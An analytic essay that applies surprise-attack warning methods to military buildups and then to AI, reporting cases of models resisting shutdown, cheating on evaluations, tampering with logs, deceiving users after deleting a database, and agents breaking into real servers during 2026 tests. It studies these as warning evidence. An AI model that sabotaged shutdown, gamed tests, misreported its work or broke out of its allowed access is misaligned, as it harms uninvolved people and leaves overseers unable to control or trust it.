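People who believe in a method also tend to judge its record generously. Grabo credits indicator analysis with a "demonstrably good record", including a correct forecast of North Korea's attack in June 1950. Later in the same book, she says the United States was not even alerted to the possibility of that attack. Both statements can be true, because a few analysts did expect it, but only the second describes what the government as a whole knew.

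Scoring the defender's preparations instead of the forecast avoids some of these difficulties. Davis reports that a 1996 working group proposed asking whether a country was ready enough for the danger, not whether the attack surprised it. By that measure Washington did badly in 1990, when it took very few precautions, and fairly well in 1994, whatever Saddam intended. But a government could earn a perfect score by staying on alert all the time, so the assessment also has to include the cost of readiness.

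### Looking for a base rate

The best-known statistics on confrontations between states come from Correlates of War, an academic project that catalogs wars and lesser disputes since 1816. Its data include roughly 2,400 militarized disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and about one in twenty of these became a war.

That figure shows that most confrontations end without war, but it is not the base rate a warning analyst needs. Many of the disputes, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, involved no buildup. The project also counts a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle, so the invasion of Czechoslovakia does not count, although it was what the analysts of 1968 were trying to predict. The data leave out most ordinary exercises too, because an exercise counts only if a government used it openly to threaten another state.

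An analyst can calculate a narrower rate for Russia alone. Russia held 13 main strategic exercises, one each year from 2009 to 2021, and none turned directly into an invasion. Zapad-2021 came closest, because Russia left behind equipment and units that it used to invade Ukraine five months later. Yet Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008 and on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 all came during or shortly after an exercise of some kind. Commentators who feared an attack in 2017 reasoned from the fact that nearly every Russian invasion has accompanied an exercise. To judge the risk, they needed the share of exercises that accompany an invasion, which is very small.

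Researchers have done little to fill the gap. Appleget and colleagues quote the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found little scholarship on which indicators leaders and intelligence agencies use to assess intentions. Statistical studies of exercises have mostly examined how drills affect the behaviour of other states. Raymond Kuo and Brian Blankenship, for example, found that joint exercises could encourage the partners to escalate their disputes, though formal alliances reduced the effect. Such findings are useful for deciding whether to hold an exercise, but they don't show how often a buildup with field hospitals and full depots ends in attack. To work that out, someone would have to record the preparations in a large number of buildups, including those that no attack followed.

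### Do great buildups usually end in action?

Grabo held that states do not usually make large, expensive buildups "without the expectation or intention of using" them. The twelve crises partly support her view. Five of the eight large buildups ended in attack, in 1945, 1968, 1973, 1990 and 2022. The Soviet forces facing China, Brasstacks and India's mobilization did not. Leaving out Brasstacks because it was an exercise makes the ratio five out of seven, while adding the smaller buildups of 1994 and spring 2021 to the original eight makes it five out of ten.

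So attacks followed between 50 and about 70 per cent of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because invasions that go ahead are much more likely to become well known than those that are cancelled. This evidence is therefore too weak to say that attacks "usually" follow, though a great buildup still deserves far more alarm than the one-in-twenty rate for disputes in general would suggest.

Grabo thought that haste was a common mark of real preparations for war, and that the Soviet buildup against China lacked it. That buildup took years, while forces rushed towards Czechoslovakia in weeks. But India's mobilization was also hasty, beginning within days of the attack on parliament and disrupting the whole army, and it did not lead to war.

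Her claim covered intention as well as action, and India may have intended to attack if Pakistan conceded nothing. If conditional intentions count, India's case supports her claim. But so would the case of almost any state that seriously tries to coerce another, and the claim would no longer help a government decide whether war is coming.

Her five questions about whether an attack makes sense work better in this case than her rule about buildups. In 2002 India was committed to its aim and had half a million troops in place. But it was doubtful that an invasion could stop militants from crossing into Kashmir, American pressure on Musharraf offered another way to get results, and both countries had nuclear weapons, so the risk was enormous. An analyst who asked the five questions would have answered at least two with something close to no, and so had good reason to think India less likely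 to attack than the buildup suggested.

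## AI systems: telling a real event from a test result

Grabo's five questions are about leaders who weigh an aim against a risk. An AI model can gain the ability to break into a computer network without any such deliberation. The ability may be a by-product of training the model to write software, and its developer may discover it only by testing. Researchers regularly get alarming results in such tests, and somebody has to judge which of them would also occur outside the tests.

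### What would count as crossing a threshold

An AI threshold crossing is a change in what AI systems can do, or in what people rely on them to do, in real use, not only in tests or trials. Reliance depends on decisions by companies and governments. The systems themselves can cross a threshold in two ways. A capability may start to work in real conditions, as when a model helps an untrained person complete a difficult laboratory procedure, rather than only answering exam questions about it. Or a model may start behaving harmfully outside tests, for example by deceiving the people who use it at work.

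The comparison with armies is weakest on preparation. An invader has to bring up fuel, shells and blood because fighting uses them up. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, which outsiders can sometimes observe, but they can infer little from this about what the model will be able to do. Once the model has an ability, somebody can use it without any further buildup. A capability is also not a decision to attack, since a model that can write malicious software may never do so, or may do so only for a user nobody is watching.

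Observers of AI have one advantage over analysts of surprise attack because they can give a model the same task a hundred times and change one condition at a time. No analyst could rerun July 1990 with a better Kuwaiti offer to see whether Iraq would still invade. Researchers can then measure how often a model behaves a certain way under each condition. Students of surprise attack have mostly lacked such rates, though the rates for a model describe only its behaviour in tests.

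### Seven indicators and a scale of warning

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February report for a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, applied indications and warning directly to AI. They wanted to watch for loss of control, a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. After four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, further interviews and two crisis simulations, they proposed seven indicators:

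- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to follow instructions
- manipulation, such as finding and exploiting susceptible users
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorized resource acquisition, such as obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operators allowed
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is the wrong one elsewhere
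- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour through use and updates.

They also proposed a scale of warning levels. "Production" here means systems in ordinary use.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
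| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

They took no position on which level applied at the time.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep Grabo's distinction between an indicator and an indication, but count laboratory results as indications. An indication can therefore be something a researcher got a model to do in an invented situation, which is closer to a war game than to a troop movement.

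### Which of the seven still discriminate

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and production, but that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. If both statements are right, the mere presence of an indicator cannot be strong evidence of that potential.

The reason is that the numerator of the likelihood ratio is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. An indicator that appears in half of the systems that stay under control has a ratio of at most 2, and one that appears in nearly all of them has a ratio of at most about 1. Nobody can estimate the numerator from experience, because no loss of control has occurred.

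Some of the seven cover ordinary faults. The examples of goal misgeneralization include a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there in training. They also include coding assistants that write insecure code, as human programmers do. Drift covers gradual changes that many frequently updated products might show. Developers should fix such faults, but finding one is almost no evidence that they are losing control of a system.

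Other indicators become more useful when analysts narrow them. The research group Palisade tested whether models would let their computing environment shut down mid-task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When Palisade made it clearer that shutdown took priority, sabotage became rarer, though some models still did it. Confusion about which instruction took priority probably caused the sabotage that disappeared, so the sabotage that remained is better evidence of resistance. "Resists shutdown despite a clear instruction" would be a more precise indicator than "self-preserving behaviour".

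In February, unauthorized resource acquisition was probably the best indicator for telling a real event from a test result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe eleven groups of cases and match each to one or more indicators. They match none to this indicator, although a few would fit. In an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, the model got a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. But there was less evidence that this indicator had already appeared than there was for the others, so a clear case on a real network would have been more informative. Several such cases became known that summer.

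### From research to production

The warning levels depend heavily on whether a behaviour appears in research or in production. This distinction is somewhat informative, because in ordinary use no experimenter has arranged the situation to provoke the behaviour. For example, in 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

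But the step separates real events from test results less well than it seems to. Several research findings on one indicator are enough for Level 2, so the level can rise without any incident in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether an event must meet every criterion for a level or only one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw three indicators in the database case (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), along with concealment and real damage, all of which are criteria for Level 4. If one criterion is enough, the deletion of a single database put the world at Level 4 in 2025, which they can hardly have intended.

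Counts of production incidents also grow with use. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a million tasks will produce about ten incidents and 100 million about 1,000, even though the models are no worse. An analyst needs to know the incident rate and how many incidents go unreported. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that people often dismiss such behaviour in production as "glitches". The public count could therefore stay too low for a long time and then jump when people start looking.

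Developers can run their most capable models internally without releasing them. A scale that relies on incidents in ordinary use may be slow to reflect problems with those models.

### A biology trial and a disputed measurement

A test can make a model look more useful than it is. AI models have outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models help beginners do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use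 leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet without AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models often gave wrong answers on the more specialized steps, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The written tests had been a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve with these models.

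The trial can mislead in the other direction, because only nine people finished. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards suggested AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval for that estimate also includes the possibility of no effect.

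The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore valid only for its date, like an entry of "looked for and absent" on a warning list. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials that a beginner acting alone would first have to obtain.

For software, even the scoring of a test can be uncertain. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task,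 the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its leading rivals.

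How to score a cheat depends on the threshold. A company that wants to give a model a month of programming work should count a cheat as a failure, because the work would not get done as asked. Someone who wants to know whether the model can get around restrictions should count it as a success, and a more ingenious cheat is more worrying. For its usual figure, METR counts cheats as failures, as the company would. METR published these results on 26 June, and about two weeks later OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a different test broke into another company's servers.

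### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments from September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, the models often mentioned that somebody might be evaluating them. Covert misbehaviour became rarer when they were aware of this and more common when they were not, so some of their good behaviour was due to the test. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

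This makes a clean result hard to interpret. METR found the model's open cheating mildly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning can be sound, even though it resembles General DeWitt's argument in 1942 that the absence of sabotage was a sign of sabotage to come.

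Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a new model has a 60 per cent chance of being openly faulty, a 30 per cent chance of being well behaved and a 10 per cent chance of hiding its faults. Tests then find nothing wrong. The probability of that result is 0.9 if the model is well behaved or hiding its faults, but only 0.05 if it is openly faulty. By Bayes' rule, the chance of hidden faults rises from 10 to 23 per cent, while the chance of any fault at all falls from 70 to 31 per cent. METR's worry concerns the chance of hidden faults, whereas DeWitt in effect claimed that the chance of any fault would rise.

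### The incidents disclosed from July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. Anthropic then searched its past evaluations and found three break-ins by its Claude models. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed another case from its own testing.

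The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and, for Anthropic, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The numbers of OpenAI agents come from METR, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
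| Dates of the activity | Unauthorized activity from May; attack on Hugging Face 10–13 July | Earliest case in April | 25–28 July |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, 700 of them in the attack | 6 of 141,006 test runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs |
| Real targets | Hugging Face and an application on another cloud platform | Three organizations | An open-source software project and individual people |
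| Known consequences | Agents obtained some private data and credentials | Unauthorized access; software from one run reached 15 unrelated systems | No resulting harm found |

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the weaknesses and reported the attack to law enforcement. In the AISI case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

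A chronology of the kind Grabo recommended spreads the events over about four months, but the three disclosures came within three weeks, which made it look as if something had suddenly changed. Anthropic found its April case only because it went looking after the news about Hugging Face. The cases are also not fully independent, since Mythos 5 appears in two of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in two. In all of them, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

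Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some early warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. They cleared the problem without realizing its importance, and the evaluations resumed. As before many surprise attacks, the evidence existed but had not reached the people making the decision.

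### Tests, real events or both

The incidents could reasonably be called test results, because they all happened during evaluations and the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI had misconfigured some of its runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed within the rules.

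But the servers, passwords and people were real, and the people had not agreed to take part. Similarly, if troops on exercise cross a border and seize a police post, the neighbour has lost the post whatever the exercise scenario was. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy group IAPS, contrasts the attack with two earlier cases. In one, humans had directed Claude during an intrusion. In the other, a simulated user had told it to break out of its test environment, and it did not go on to attack anyone else.

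The incidents were therefore both tests and real events. They are much stronger evidence for a threshold based on capability than for one based on harmful behaviour in ordinary use. They show that a capability works in real conditions more convincingly than a benchmark could, because Hugging Face's defences were not built as a test for models. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and could not say how likely it would be there.

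Agents can be wrong about whether they are in a test, so their beliefs don't settle whether an event was real. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet was real, its next step would be a real attack and "not okay". It then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. Some of the Russian soldiers who invaded Ukraine in February 2022 had likewise thought they were on an exercise. AISI has mixed evidence about what its agent believed.

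This need not conflict with the finding that models behave better when they recognize a test, because the two beliefs are different. A model that believes its honesty is being tested may behave well, while one that believes its targets are fake may attack them freely. Training models on many artificial scenarios could plausibly encourage both beliefs.

The affair is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, AISI has no model to sell, and the affair led state attorneys general to order OpenAI to preserve its records.

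The Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at Level 2 of its scale on 6 August. That rating looks too low by the scale's own criteria, because the Institute found three indicators in the AISI case alone, and finding two in the same system is a criterion for Level 3. The Institute also treated the incidents as having reached deployment, whereas AISI insists that its case was a controlled evaluation. The scale has no category for a test with real victims, so it would be clearer to record separately where the agent was running, whom it affected, which safeguards were on and whether a human had told it to do what it did.

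None of the incidents was a loss of control as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it, because people stopped the agents. AISI did so within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after an alert on 19 July, more than two months after the first message on the board.

Comparisons provide the best evidence that the models had changed, and not only the tests. Earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, according to the Institute's account of OpenAI's disclosure. In some of AISI's runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain the rule-breaking.

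Outsiders have had limited means of checking further. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the first two months of unauthorized activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it and tried to tamper with logs. Any later inquiry that relies on such logs has to allow for false entries. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations of whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

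OpenAI, which delayed some training after the incident, has published a partial answer to the first question. Its review found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system, and unauthorized messages between agents, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Such a rise is a departure from a baseline, and a developer could watch for it before giving a model any difficult test. OpenAI measured it only afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight.

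## AI developers and states: commitments that would mark a real change

The break-ins of summer 2026 were good evidence of what some models could do, but not of how far any company or government relied on them. Relying on AI usually requires giving something up. For example, a company that thinks its models can do research has a reason to give them computing power it could have sold. A company that only wants attention has less reason to do this, because it can publish a blog post instead.

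An analyst can judge such steps much as she would judge an army's blood stocks, by weighing three explanations: the company may be relying on AI in a new way, experimenting, or putting on a display for investors, regulators or rivals. A company with a lot to gain from a display may spend heavily on it, as a serious bluffer might.

### Candidate discriminators

All the ratings in this table are proposals and are not based on a record of past cases. Cost includes lost sales. Perishability is how soon the organization must pay again to keep the step going. It is very high for computing power because nobody can store an unused hour of chip time. Rarity is how seldom the step occurs in ordinary experimentation, and it matters most for the likelihood ratio.

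| Step | Cost | Perishability | Irreversibility | Rarity | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer moves computing power from customers to automated research for months | High | High | Low | High | A large training run, weak sales |
| Developer removes human approval from decisions that are hard to undo | Low at first | Low | Moderate | Moderate, and falling | Cost cutting |
| Developer's research stays much faster, by an outside measurement | None in itself | High; needs repeated measurement | Low | High | More chips, better data |
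| Developer withholds a finished model for six months or more | Very high | High | High | High | A faulty model, legal risk |
| Developer adopts security that slows its own staff | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Fear of theft |
| State takes computing power from its own companies | High | High | Low | High | War, a chip shortage |
| State adds power stations and chips | Very high | Low | Moderate | Low | Commercial demand |
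| A state's researchers stop publishing at the same time | Moderate | Low | Low | High in universities, low in companies | Trade secrets, other war work |
| State moves researchers to a restricted site | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Other weapons research |

Moving computing power from customers to research is the nearest equivalent to the Soviet army's taking trucks from the harvest in 1968. The company loses income every day it does this, and its customers notice slower service, tighter limits on use or higher prices. A company with spare chips can expand its research without these effects, so the analyst should look for signs of a shortage among customers.

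Unlike the other steps, faster research is a result, and nobody has to give anything up to get it. It is still worth watching because the people making the commitments would be hoping for it. It is also the step for which 2026 produced the most evidence.

### How much of its research Anthropic gives to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the purpose is to let the public see progress that happens inside companies.

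The first figure is an index based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

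According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic drew on internal records, including messages on Slack, its office chat system. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic compared these with a set of tasks from January and found no increase in wholly new kinds of work for humans. The comparison was worthwhile because people might have moved on to harder jobs that the index left out. But because Claude helped to grade itself, an outsider should want people to re-grade a sample.

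Even a perfect index would not measure speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. If the index shares are shares of working time, and the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, people working with Claude would also have to do the remaining 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast. That is plausible, since Claude also assists with most of the remainder, but it does not follow from the index.

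Other measures of the same company give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff with the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR, which found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and published the result in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

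| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads | Under 1 per cent in February, 26 per cent in August | A Claude-based agent sorted the tasks |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | More code may not mean more progress |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Quick answers to informal polls |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

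The results differ so much partly because a faster worker often has to wait. An engineer may write code in an hour that used to take a day, then wait just as long as before for an experiment to run. The Decoder reported in the summer that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence for this reason, and because staff had put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had objected to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The benchmark measure is the best of the four because it measures research output rather than how busy people were.

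### The twofold threshold

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in its safety policy during 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company would reach the threshold when AI assistance doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The company was less sure in an unpublished version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

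"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's larger assessment drew on 11 weeks of access between August and October, with about 15 staff interviews and data on models the public had not seen. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

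METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80 per cent. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast. At that share, research would have to be 2.25 times as fast overall for AI alone to have doubled the pace. METR's evidence is far too uncertain to distinguish these cases. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought from reading the report and the policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

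METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. Benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and automating more of the research could speed it up further.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall progress. In the second, Anthropic was forecasting that it would be ready, but some readers will have understood that the event had already happened,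 a problem warning analysts would recognize.

Because this change is gradual, nobody can give it a date. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. Part of that rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it does not measure how much research sped up in those weeks. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say whether the pace has doubled or, if it has, in which month.

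A better threshold would allow for this uncertainty. A company could agree in advance that it has crossed the threshold when two outside measurements, three months apart, both put the lower end of the interval above a stated figure. METR's result would count as the first of the two if that figure were 1.4, but not if it were 2. This rule would take slightly longer to give an answer, but the answer wouldn't depend on one noisy estimate.

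### Human review and computing power

Removing people from important work would be a sign of reliance, but people already saw very little of what Anthropic's agents did. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

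Ordinary users were also giving up control. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its coding assistant approve most of its own actions by default from 14 August for several kinds of subscriber. "Human approval removed" is therefore becoming a poor indicator because it is now routine, just as blood supplies would be if armies took them on every exercise.

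Analysts could count only decisions that are hard to undo. These might include starting a very large training run, changing the system that monitors the AI agents, or deploying a new model internally. A company that let AI make such decisions without a person's consent for several months would be trusting it with something the company could lose. A trial on a copy of the network would not count.

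Anthropic has made a start by publishing figures on its computing power. During one week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI was driving. One week's figures can't show a trend, and the company warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety. The most useful figure for judging reliance would be the monthly share of all computing power that goes to automated research instead of to customers. Anthropic expects its published numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down, so an analyst would need to know about any such agreement before interpreting a fall.

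### OpenAI's research intern and its danger levels

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

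The claim is believable, but it is weak evidence that the company has changed. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, decided when it had reached it, and gave up almost nothing by announcing it. The evidence would be stronger if the company had stopped hiring junior researchers or cut customers' access to make room for the AI interns. OpenAI aims to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders could prepare now by writing down what the company would do differently if it had one.

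OpenAI also rates its models by level of danger. In February, as a precaution, it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the next level up, and on 1 September it rated Astra "Critical".

A precautionary designation is like an alert ordered in case the other side attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company applies it to every model that has the dangerous ability and to half of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. A company determined never to miss a dangerous model will designate more of its harmless ones, which lowers the ratio further.

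The "Critical" designation is better evidence, because OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the ability to affirming that the model had it. OpenAI also restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But the release began only two days after the designation. OpenAI gave up some sales to customers who wanted the restricted functions but kept the rest, so the cost was probably small compared with the value of the launch.

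### Pauses and withheld models

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, a pause Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September, when an agent got past a network filter during training, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

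These steps cost more than a designation, since chips reserved for training earn nothing while idle. But they are much better evidence that OpenAI had a problem than that its models had reached a new level of ability, because a company would also withhold a weak model that ignored instructions. To avoid mistaking caution for a sign of capability, an observer can ask what the company is protecting against. If it withholds a model that works well, obeys instructions and has customers willing to pay for it, the model's ability is the most likely remaining reason.

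The length of a delay also matters. In *AI #196*, thezvi noted that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November. If that model replaced the shelved one, OpenAI's customers waited less than two months for it. Delays of that length happen for ordinary engineering reasons, so the table specifies six months.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also assigned more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

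Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. At double the old pace, six weeks of work would produce as much progress as three months did before. Both figures exaggerate the loss, since Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods while they wait.

The staff transfers may be more informative than the delay, because moving senior people off reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and pretraining hurts the company's main business, while a public announcement alone does not. But the announcement had several audiences. Amodei was calling for laws that would slow every company, and a voluntary delay makes that request more credible. An analyst should wait to see whether the 100 employees are still in their new jobs in the spring.

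The restricted clusters fit several explanations. They make models harder to steal, and they probably slow the staff who work in them. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, but Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. A company with ordinary models and the usual fear of hackers might take the same precautions. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic restricted one line of research far more tightly than its other trade secrets.

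### Whether the companies are exaggerating

AI companies can profit from frightening claims, because investors may pay more for a company whose product seems to be improving itself. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever when it gave METR access, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

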